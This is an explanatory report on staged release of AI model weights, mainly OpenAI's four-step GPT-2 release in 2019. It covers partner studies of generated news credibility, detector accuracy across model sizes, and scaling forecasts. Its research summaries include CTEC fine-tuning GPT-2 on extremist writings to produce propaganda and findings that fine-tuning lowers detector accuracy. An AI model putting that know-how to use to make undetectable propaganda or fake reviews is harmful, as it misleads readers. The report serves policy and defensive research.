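# Staged release of model weights and what each stage reveals

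## What staged release is and what it assumes

In a staged release, a developer publishes an AI model in planned steps, pausing after each one to look for misuse and collect research findings before deciding on the next. The main case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and published in four versions, each larger than the last, over about nine months. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to produce deceptive text in bulk, and hoped to learn enough during the earlier stages to judge whether it could publish it.

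### Weights, and why publishing them is final

A language model consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, on which the program does arithmetic. Developers measure a model's size by counting its parameters. Training sets their values. GPT-2's training program went through text from 8 million web pages, predicting each word from the words before it and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Whatever the model learns in training is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them, the program and a large enough computer can type the opening of a text and have the model continue it.

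Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change what it does, and it usually takes far less data and computing than the original training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, describes a version fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews that could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. OpenAI presented this as a demonstration of control over the output, but it could also help someone who wanted fake reviews. Three months later, OpenAI listed the review generator among the things it had considered when deciding what to publish.

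Instead of releasing the weights, a developer can offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers while users send text to it through a web page or an API, which lets other software send the requests. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. With hosted access, a developer can monitor what users do, limit how many requests they make and revoke their access. Solaiman notes that once people can download a model, misuse becomes difficult to track and users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters.

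An open-weight release publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and the developer cannot undo it. The developer can take the file off its own site, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing their copies, and the developer cannot fix faults in them. If the developer instead hosts the model and controls access, it can release the model, watch what happens, and withdraw it if problems appear. A developer that wants to publish weights has to look for those problems beforehand, or first publish something less than the whole and learn from that.

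How much a release matters also depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. Spammers, for example, could already operate without language models. If an equally good model is already on the internet, releasing another adds little risk, even if both can be misused. OpenAI made a similar argument in May 2019, when it defended publishing the second version of GPT-2 partly because many actors could already train something similar.

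### Three conditions

In this report, a release is staged if access grows in steps, the developer pauses after each step to gather evidence, and the next step depends on that evidence. The usual definitions cover only the first two conditions. OpenAI described staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess the models and the effects of releasing them. Solaiman describes release "over a predetermined amount of time", with the intervals used for monitoring and research on potential harms. Neither definition requires that the findings be able to change the schedule, and a predetermined period suggests that they may not.

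Staged release differs from simple delay because later releases depend on evidence from earlier ones. A developer that finishes a model in January and publishes it in July has delayed it. Testing the model in-house during those months does not make the release staged, because nobody can observe how the public uses a model it does not have. A developer that announces four release dates and keeps to them whatever happens is also not staging, because it is following a timetable rather than responding to evidence. Delay may still be useful because it gives other people time to prepare, but it does not help the developer decide whether to proceed.

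Developers can stage a release by size or by access. Staging by size means releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Each stage is irreversible, so the developer can only decide whether to release the larger versions. Staging by access means gradually expanding what people can do with a single model, for example by offering hosted use first and releasing the weights last. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access started, as Solaiman recounts. OpenAI moved another image generator, DALL·E 2, from a hosted interface to an API after seven months. It could have reversed that step because an API keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

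When a developer stages a release by size, it sees what people do with full control of a weaker model. When it stages by access, it sees what people do with the real model while filters and account rules still restrict them and they may be unable to fine-tune it. Neither approach shows what people would do with full control of the real model, which is the situation the developer has to decide about.

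### The release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to call its approach a staged release only in May, when it revised its earlier stance on withholding, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

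OpenAI released the third version on 20 August, along with a six-month follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019). ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reports that the full model came out on 5 November. A window is the time between one stage and the decision on the next. In the table below, it is measured to the day of the next release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Window that followed |
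|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | 78 days |
| 3 May (probable day) | 355 million | 23% | 109 days |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | 77 days |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | none |

The 3 May date comes from files in *gpt-2*, OpenAI's code repository for the model, because OpenAI's May announcement doesn't give a day. If the release was a few days earlier or later, the lengths of the first two windows would change, but their sum would still be 187 days. The two smallest versions, 124M and 355M, often appear in writing from 2019 as 117M and 345M because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, as it explains in the notes to the code.

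OpenAI worried that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People already wrote such things by hand, and the worry was that a model would cut the cost of each piece and so increase the volume. Larger versions were a greater concern because they wrote coherent text more reliably. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that it released the four versions separately for this reason, and that staggering them left time for risk analysis.

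Learning about misuse was only one of OpenAI's stated reasons for going slowly. In February it hoped to limit the number of organisations that could reproduce the model at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications. It also wanted others to adapt, writing that the public would have to become more sceptical of text found online and that somebody would have to build countermeasures. To help with this, it published sample texts from all four versions in May, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings, so that outside researchers could work on recognising the output of models they did not have.

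OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none exist "you have to generate" the evidence yourself. Other developers released larger language models between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give others a test case of the whole process. This gave it a reason for the last pause separate from anything the pause might reveal about misuse.

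### Two sources of evidence

The evidence OpenAI gathered between releases came from two distinct sources. One was commissioned research, in which a developer gives a model to chosen researchers under an agreement and they measure something about it, such as how credible readers find its text. This research does not require a public release. OpenAI treated "partnership-based sharing" as a separate mechanism alongside staging, and in May it was already sharing the two larger versions with partners. By August, four research organisations were analysing the full model, which OpenAI did not release publicly until November.

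The other source was observation of what the public did with the versions already out. This requires a release, because a laboratory study can show that a propagandist could fine-tune the model for a cause, but not whether any would bother to. However, a developer has no logs of what people do with downloaded weights, so for its May decision OpenAI relied on evidence of real-world use and on educated guesses, which it called "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses".

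In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could change the plan. It did not say which findings, or how much malicious use, would be enough. In November, OpenAI reported one partner's result that made it more inclined to publish, and said that monitoring had found "no strong evidence" of misuse.

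### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's reasons are scattered over several posts. Put in order, the case for staging a release by size rests on five premises.

1. A stage tells us about the next. What people do with the published version, and what researchers find in it, has to carry over to the larger version still held back. OpenAI judged the misuse risk of its second version to be higher than that of the first and substantially lower than that of the full model. A useful stage must therefore be weak enough to publish safely and yet similar enough to its successor to be informative about it.

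2. Misuse begins within the window. The onset lag is the time from a release to the first misuse of a given kind. In that time somebody has to hear of the model, get it running, perhaps fine-tune it, and find a use for it that beats whatever they were doing before. For GPT-2 the premise requires that all this take less than about two and a half to three and a half months, depending on the stage.

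3. The misuse would be noticed. The detection probability is the chance that misuse which has begun comes to somebody's attention before the window closes, and that the developer hears of it. The chance that a window catches a given misuse is then the chance that it begins in time, multiplied by the detection probability. If each were one half (the figures are only an illustration), a developer would have seen one such misuse in four when it came to decide.

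4. Withholding the next stage keeps the capability from misusers. This depends on the replication lag, the time until someone else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers were able to reproduce its results and publish them. It claimed only that its strategy would reduce the number of organisations in a position to do so at first. The premise holds for as long as people who would misuse the larger model can neither build it, nor obtain it from someone who has, nor get the same results from something else.

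5. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of delay. On one side stands the marginal risk of the larger model over the length of the pause. On the other are the uses that people have to wait for, among which OpenAI expected writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition, and the research that outsiders cannot do in the meantime. Some of that research is defensive. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built his own open version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that such models were the best available tools for identifying the text they produce, so that withholding one also holds up the countermeasures.

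Not every purpose of a staged release depends on all five assumptions. Observing public use can inform the next decision only if misuse starts early, is detected, and resembles what people would do with the larger model. A partner who studies the unreleased model directly doesn't need those assumptions, but must still infer from laboratory results how people outside the laboratory would behave. Giving others time to adapt requires that misusers not obtain the larger model in the meantime and that the benefits of the delay outweigh its drawbacks, but it doesn't require the developer to learn anything.

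## What OpenAI's research partners found in 2019

By August 2019, OpenAI had partnered with four research organisations, each studying a different question about GPT-2. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her co-author Miles McCain were testing whether people believe news stories that the model writes. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at what extremists could do with the model. A group at the University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs that reveal a model's leaning towards certain kinds of output. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin were studying whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone fine-tunes the model, and whether a detector that works on one language model also works on others.

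OpenAI published results from Cornell and CTEC. Neither the technical report it updated in November nor the post announcing the final release included results from Oregon or Texas.

### The terms of access

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises the contract OpenAI drew up for its partners. Partners received a copy of the model, a secure interface for generating text from the larger versions, or both. They paid nothing, but could use the model only for research purposes listed in an exhibit to their own contract. They could not pass it to anyone else, use it commercially or publish anything derived from it without permission. They had to report on their progress every four weeks and give OpenAI a written account of their findings at the end. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

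A partner also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This rule makes sense for a paper that could help people misuse the model. But it also gave OpenAI some control over whether evidence about its own model was published, and evidence that the model was dangerous would be the easiest to withhold on safety grounds. The report mentions no refusal, and it includes as an appendix CTEC's study, which found that propagandists could use the model.

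Each agreement took long negotiation, which is one reason this kind of research is hard to expand. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, much as genetics researchers share data. They also warn that each added partner makes a leak or hack more likely. A publicly released model avoids both problems because anyone can study it without asking. For example, David Adelani and colleagues, who were not among the four partners, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon.

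### Cornell's hand-picked news stories

Kreps and McCain began in July 2019 with the 355M version, which had been public since May. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had it continue the text 20 times, and kept the three most convincing results. About 500 people in an online survey then read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article.

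*Not Your Father's Bots*, Kreps and McCain's *Foreign Affairs* article about the study, reprinted in Majalla, reports that 72% of the group that read the most successful synthetic story found it credible. The figure was 58% for the least successful synthetic story and 83% for the real article. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible synthetic story was not statistically different.

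The study's design imitated a campaign in which a person writes a false opening and the model writes the rest. Picking the best of 20 outputs made sense, since a propagandist would do the same. But the opening used in the survey was true and described a real event, so readers were judging a mixture of real and invented news. No group read a fake written by a person. The study could therefore show that GPT-2's text was believable, but not how much the model would help a propagandist who can already write.

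The methodological *Appendix* (2020) explains how the researchers chose the stories. They looked for correct grammar, correct names and titles, and text that stayed on its subject (one output drifted from Kim Jong Un to an Easter cake). It gives two examples of factual errors that ruled a story out. In one, Congressman Ted Lieu chaired a committee that does not exist, and in the other, DPRK stood for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the three stories that the *Appendix* reprints as the ones readers saw. A majority in every group had accepted stories with mistakes that the researchers considered obvious.

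Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the two larger versions, using groups of about 100 readers and prompts of one or two sentences. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the hand-picked 355M stories credible about 66% of the time. They rated the stories from the 774M and 1.5B versions about as highly as real *Times* journalism, "at around 75%". One of the 774M stories scored higher than both the real article and everything from the 1.5B version.

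That leaves two figures for the *Times*, 83% and about 75%. The first comes from the July round, which had 125 readers in each group. The later rounds had 504 and 507 participants, about a hundred more than needed for four groups reading synthetic stories, so a fresh group probably read the real article each time. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more about one time in seven. The report's sentence could also mean that the 75% applies only to the synthetic stories. Either way, the 83% comes from one group reading one article, and the difference between the two figures is almost as large as the nine points separating the 355M stories from those of the larger versions.

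None of this research needed a public release. Kreps and McCain used the public version in the first round by choice, because a real campaign would have had to, but OpenAI could have given them the same model under contract. The later rounds depended on private access. (The *Appendix* dates the 774M round to 10 August in one place and 9 September in another. The August edition of OpenAI's report already contained the result, so the earlier date is more likely, and OpenAI had not yet released that version.)

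In August OpenAI wrote that findings like Cornell's made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It announced the release of the 774M version in the same post.

### The automated follow-up

Hand-picking shows how good a model's best output is. Someone who wants text in bulk also cares about the rest, because reading and rejecting bad stories takes time. So in October Kreps and McCain tested stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program then removed leftovers such as advertising lines and requests to subscribe, and cut off incomplete final sentences. The researchers used 200 randomly chosen stories from each version, and each reader saw a different one.

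Readers rated their story from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three answers and rescaled the total from 1 to 10. A story would score about 7 from a reader who answered "somewhat" to all three questions.

| Version | Readers | Mean credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 203 | 6.07 |
| 774M | 199 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 207 | 6.91 |

Each version has about twice as many parameters as the one before it. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second 0.19, and only the first gain was statistically significant. Kreps and McCain concluded that the full model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse than the 774M version.

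These numbers are weak support for that conclusion. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two models are equally good, and the researchers expected that a larger sample would make the difference significant. The *Appendix* does not give the spread of the scores, but its reliability statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 for the gain from 774M to 1.5B, so the data are compatible both with no improvement and with one nearly as large as the previous step.

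The averages may also hide a difference among the highest scores. Nineteen readers gave a 1.5B story the highest possible score and 19 gave one a 9, compared with 14 and 14 for the 774M version. Kreps and McCain took this as a sign that the full model's best stories were better, but a difference of five readers in 200 is well within chance, and they later found no detectable difference between the two sets of scores as a whole.

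The survey was also limited because every story continued the same sentence about the same ship. It did not cover phishing, spam or impersonation, which OpenAI had also worried about, or what any of the three versions could do after fine-tuning. The readers were better educated than Americans as a whole, and more of them were Democrats. Kreps and McCain thought educated readers might be quicker to spot errors, in which case the scores would be too low for the general public.

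### Why readers overlooked mistakes

After readers in the October survey rated a story's credibility, they were asked to explain their ratings. Many said they could not follow the story's logic. One pointed out that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and another that it left the United States out of the UN Security Council.

Readers who believed the story they were given often cited reasons that had little to do with whether it was true. They mentioned quotations, specific details, statements by officials and a neutral tone, all of which GPT-2 could imitate without getting any facts right. Others relied on what they already thought of those involved. Several considered President Trump so unpredictable that strange events seemed plausible, and one thought the story fitted the way North Korea behaves. Another remembered the missile launches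 but was unsure of the ambassador's name, which few people could have checked from memory.

Kreps and McCain published only some of these answers and did not count how often each reason came up, so the answers suggest an explanation but do not establish it. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might be the author. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question was about credibility and most people in 2019 had no reason to think of a machine.

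### The journal version

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) presented the work in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* a year after the final release. The new co-author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI and had helped write its report on the release. The article discloses this, and also that OpenAI had granted early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research herself. The article's reference list names Kreps, McCain and three CTEC researchers as co-authors of OpenAI's report, so the partners were collaborators rather than outside auditors.

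The article describes an experiment that OpenAI's report omits. On 9 September 2019, eight weeks before the final release, 1,506 people read a story about migrants travelling towards the US border. Some read a real article from the *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press or Fox News. Others read a continuation that the 1.5B version had generated from the first sentence of one of those articles, with or without a warning that the text might be false or AI-generated. Two people had ranked 20 outputs to choose the best one for the test.

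Readers' party loyalties strongly affected which stories they found credible, but reading a story did little to change their views on immigration. Republicans supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whatever they had read. This matters more than the credibility scores for judging the danger of GPT-2, since a propagandist usually wants to change minds, not just to sound plausible. However, the test covered only one story, read once, on an issue where most Americans had already taken sides. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a later study of newer models, found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones.

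The September experiment required private access to the model but not a public release stage. OpenAI did not cite the experiment in November, and Kreps and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2020, three months after the full model became public.

The surveys do not fully support the statement in the article's summary that people are largely incapable of telling AI-generated text from human writing. Participants in the first two experiments answered questions about whether the story was credible, not about who or what had written it. Readers can find AI-generated and human-written stories equally credible for reasons unrelated to authorship.

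### CTEC's extremist models

CTEC asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for its cause. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection.

They then generated about 50 texts with each copy, all starting from the same unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The researchers used the last sentence of the model's answer as the next prompt and repeated this until they had four passages to join together. This let them see whether the model kept to the same message over a longer text. They also generated several dozen texts without any prompt.

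To measure ideology, the researchers counted which words set each group of texts apart from the others. The unmodified GPT-2 produced a broad mix of topics, while each fine-tuned copy used the vocabulary of its sources. The researchers also used software to sort the texts into topics by shared words. One method separated the ideologies clearly, and another found recognisable topics for all of them except white supremacism. These measures show whether a text uses an ideology's vocabulary, which is easier to reproduce than its arguments. In one case the white-supremacist model produced several lines arguing against white supremacism, apparently because its sources had quoted their opponents to refute them.

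CTEC also ran the texts through a detector from the makers of GROVER, a language model similar to GPT-2. In a small sample, fine-tuning sharply reduced the share of machine-written texts the detector caught. But it hardly ever flagged human writing, so CTEC thought it could still be useful. Even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

The study did not test whether anyone would find the propaganda convincing. CTEC planned a closer analysis by linguists and a survey in which experts and ordinary readers would try to tell real extremist texts from generated ones, but had done neither when OpenAI published the report. In the main part of that report, Solaiman and colleagues write that CTEC had confirmed that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but CTEC's study contains no test with readers that could confirm this. CTEC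 also did not examine whether extremists wanted such a tool or whether it would save them much work.

CTEC does not state which size of GPT-2 it fine-tuned, and it did not compare sizes. The experiment needed only a copy of the weights and a collection of texts, so it did not depend on a public release. Someone without a contract could have done the same with a version that was already public, which makes the finding relevant to an open-weight release.

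### Oregon and Texas

The two remaining partnerships covered questions that OpenAI also studied itself. Oregon's probes were to cover biases ranging from race and gender to a model's apparent belief in conspiracy theories. OpenAI hoped to use them to document the full model "if and when" it released it, so they were mainly meant to inform users rather than to help decide on the release. In OpenAI's own tests, with 100 or more outputs per prompt, the 774M and 1.5B versions showed no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias. The larger version was somewhat more likely to answer in a language other than English.

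The University of Texas was studying whether fine-tuning defeats detectors, which was more relevant to the release decision. If fine-tuning does defeat them, a detector published alongside the weights protects people only from users who leave the model unchanged. In OpenAI's own tests, detection accuracy fell to 76% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, and text from larger versions of the model was harder to detect. Like CTEC's test, the Texas study needed only private access. OpenAI did not mention either university's findings among its reasons for releasing the full model.

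### How the findings entered the decision

Cornell's follow-up survey was the only partner result that OpenAI publicly tied to its final decision. In November OpenAI wrote that the scores made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the gain over the 774M version seemed low. OpenAI was arguing from marginal risk, meaning the risk that the larger model would add to that of the 774M version, which anyone could already download.

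Kreps and McCain could have run this survey before OpenAI released any version of the model. OpenAI had trained all four versions by February and generated the stories itself, so the researchers needed only the text, not access to the model. Their argument depends on the August release, which made the 774M version the point of comparison, but the release added nothing to what the survey measured.

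The survey found a clear gain from 355M to 774M, but by October OpenAI had already published the 774M version and could not take it back. If the result had arrived in July, the same reasoning would have counted against the August release. OpenAI did have a hint of the gain at the time, from the 66% and 75% for hand-picked stories. Comparing each version only with the last one published also lets small gains add up. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M version that was public until August, more than four times the gain over 774M that OpenAI called low.

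OpenAI had set no threshold in advance, so it had to judge Cornell's number after seeing it. It is unclear how much the number affected the decision, because OpenAI's report also cites the useful applications people had built, the lack of evidence for planned misuse, and the research on detection and bias. OpenAI also wanted to complete its test case of a staged release, which was a reason to release the model regardless of what Cornell found.

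CTEC's result was a reason to withhold the full model, but OpenAI listed it in the same post without explaining why it did not weigh against release. One possible reason is that extremists could already fine-tune the 774M version, so withholding the full model would not have stopped them. To know what they would gain from the full model, OpenAI would have needed a comparison of model sizes for propaganda, like the one Cornell had made for news stories, but CTEC had not made one.

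## Whether a smaller version shows what a larger one will do

Staging by size works only if findings about one version carry over to the next. The best direct evidence on this comes from OpenAI's experiments with detectors, because OpenAI ran the same tests on all four sizes of GPT-2. A detector is a program that classifies a passage as written by a person or a machine. If a detector built during one stage still works on the next version, the stage has helped people prepare.

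### Detection at each size

OpenAI trained its detectors on labelled passages, some written by people and some generated by GPT-2, then tested them on passages it had kept back. The human passages came from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. Half of the test passages came from people and half from GPT-2, so guessing would score 50%. Machines wrote far less than half of the text online in 2019, so the detectors' test scores overstate how useful they were for finding misuse.

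The difficulty of the task depends partly on how the user generates the text. GPT-2 calculates a probability for every candidate for the next word. Unrestricted sampling draws from all the candidates, so it occasionally picks something odd. Top-k sampling draws only from the most likely words, 40 of them in OpenAI's tests. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

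OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of neighbouring words. In notes that accompany OpenAI's published sample texts, Clark, Radford and Wu give its accuracy on each version:

| Version | Unrestricted sampling | 40 likeliest words |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Accuracy on unrestricted text fell from 88% for the smallest version to 74% for the largest. Only the two smallest versions were public between May and August 2019, and comparing them would have shown no decline. Accuracy dropped almost 12 points with the next version, the same step at which Cornell's readers later found the clearest gain in credibility.

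When each word was drawn from the 40 most likely, the text was easier to recognise, partly because it contained too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. A straight line through the detector's scores on the two smallest versions predicts 93.7% and 92.1% for the two larger ones, within a percentage point of the real figures. The detector's scores were therefore predictable under only one of the two sampling methods, and the early scores didn't show which.

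### Detectors built on an earlier version

OpenAI's stronger detector was a fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa, a language model designed to fill in missing words rather than to write. It recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues also tested how well a detector trained on one version's text classifies another's. They trained a detector on each of the 12 combinations of four model sizes and three sampling methods, then tested each detector on all 12. The table shows results for nucleus sampling, which produced the hardest text to classify.

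| Detector trained on text from | Tested on 124M | Tested on 355M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 99.3% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 774M | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| 1.5B | 96.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on the smallest version was almost perfect on that version's text, but misclassified about one passage in five when half the passages came from the full model. A detector trained on the full model's text misclassified one in 25. A defence built from the February version would have lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy with the May release, another 5.7 in August and another 11.6 in November.

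The 774M version, released in August, was a much better guide to the full GPT-2 than the February version. A detector trained on its text scored 95.7% on the full model's text, almost as high as one trained on the full model's own text. This makes sense, since the August version had half as many parameters as the full model and the February version had a twelfth. But releasing the August version also gave the public most of what OpenAI had been holding back.

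The detector trained on the full model's text scored at least 96% on every smaller version, so defenders would have been best prepared if they had seen the largest model's text first. OpenAI made this possible in May by publishing samples without releasing the larger weights.

OpenAI also tried using GPT-2 as a detector, without further training, based on the probability it assigned to each passage. When each word of the text was drawn from the 40 most likely, the smallest version detected the full model's output as well as the full model did. The small version was an adequate substitute here, but the method was poor, since the full model detected its own text 82% of the time, well below the 93% that the simple detector reached by counting words.

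In November OpenAI said it expected detection to keep getting harder as models grew. The earlier versions did show this trend. But a release decision also depends on the size of the effect, which the smallest versions did not reliably show.

### Whether releasing a generator helps to detect it

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) drew a different conclusion from similar experiments in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They trained a model called GROVER to write complete news articles, in three sizes matching the 124M, 355M and 1.5B versions of GPT-2. They then trained copies of it to detect generated articles, using 5,000 articles by GROVER and 5,000 by humans. The largest GROVER detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They argued that if developers keep strong generators private, there will be little protection against anyone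 who builds one.

That comparison favours GROVER because the rival detectors were smaller. Against articles from the largest GROVER, the best rival, the 355M version of GPT-2, scored 70.1%. A GROVER detector of the same size scored 79.5%, and the largest scored 91.6%. More than half of the gap between GPT-2 and the largest GROVER therefore came from the detector's size, and the rest from some combination of its design and its training on news.

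Zellers and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help defenders detect a stronger one's text. They trained a detector on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest GROVER, plus enough articles from the 355M version to bring the total to 5,000. The detector reached about 78% accuracy, but did little better than guessing without the extra articles. An earlier stage can evidently provide a partial defence, especially if defenders also obtain a few samples of the new model's text.

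OpenAI's results only partly agreed. RoBERTa made a better detector than a GPT-2 of the same size, although it has a different architecture and cannot readily generate text. With 356 million parameters, it detected text from a generator four times as large. Differences between the two teams' tests may explain this. Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors 5,000 machine-written articles and chose the sampling settings that were hardest for each detector, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of samples available. OpenAI accepted that releasing generators helps defence, but replied that it also enables misuse and that the defences "are not impenetrable".

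If a different model can detect the generator's text, defenders mainly need samples of that text, which a developer can publish without the weights. But Rowan Zellers argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that letting researchers query a model without giving them its weights would either fail to prevent malicious use or hamper research into defences. Researchers with the weights can try new sampling methods and new subjects, as an attacker would. His team published the weights of the smaller GROVER models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. This gave defenders the strongest version without making it public, although Zellers called the vetting time-consuming and wanted the research community to set the rules.

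### Abilities that appear suddenly

GPT-2's text became harder to detect as the model grew, but OpenAI could measure the change at every size. Staging by size faces a worse problem if the larger model has an ability that the smaller versions lack entirely. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it.

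Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" involve few-shot prompting, in which the user writes a few solved problems into the prompt, followed by a new one for the model to solve. The model's weights do not change. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 68 billion. A developer that had released either family in stages would have seen several versions fail at arithmetic before one succeeded.

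*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers will show almost nothing and then a leap, although the model has been improving all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the leap in addition scores disappeared, as Quanta Magazine explains.

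Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, small models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers doubted that the scoring method explained everything, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't use the probabilities to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

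In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. Models with the same training data and design performed about equally well at the same loss, whatever their size. On some tasks, however, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous measures.

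The gradual improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found can inform a release decision only if the developer measures it. Watching the public will rarely reveal it, because people adopt a tool when it does the whole job. A spammer has no use for a program that gets most of each message right, so there will be no misuse to report. OpenAI wrote in November that misuse becomes more likely as generated text becomes more reliable and coherent. If so, a lack of misuse of the 774M version could mean that the model was just short of being useful, and the full version might be good enough to misuse.

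### Predicting large models from small ones

Experiments on small models take little computing, so developers use them to predict how larger models will perform. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this practice as ubiquitous in language model development, for example in choosing which mixture of data to train a large model on. The predictions work best for comparisons. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a project called DataDecide compared 25 collections of training data and found that continuous measures made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large model's computing. Such a comparison is enough for someone choosing training data, but it does not show whether the resulting model will be able to write a convincing phishing message.

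Forecasts of performance on particular tasks are less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the test. One set of common-sense questions produced a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used different models and offered fewer answer choices. The analysis relies on data from two projects, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods might remove some of the difficulty.

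Tuning small models more carefully can improve predictions about larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest they used. They needed to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate trend, and could not estimate one reliably with 16 or fewer. Even with good tuning, small errors compounded as they extended the trend. A developer that trains each small version only once, with settings it has barely explored, could easily misjudge the next version.

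Lourie and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have the same abilities if their loss is equal, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A developer may therefore be able to forecast how well its next model will predict text without knowing what people will be able to do with it.

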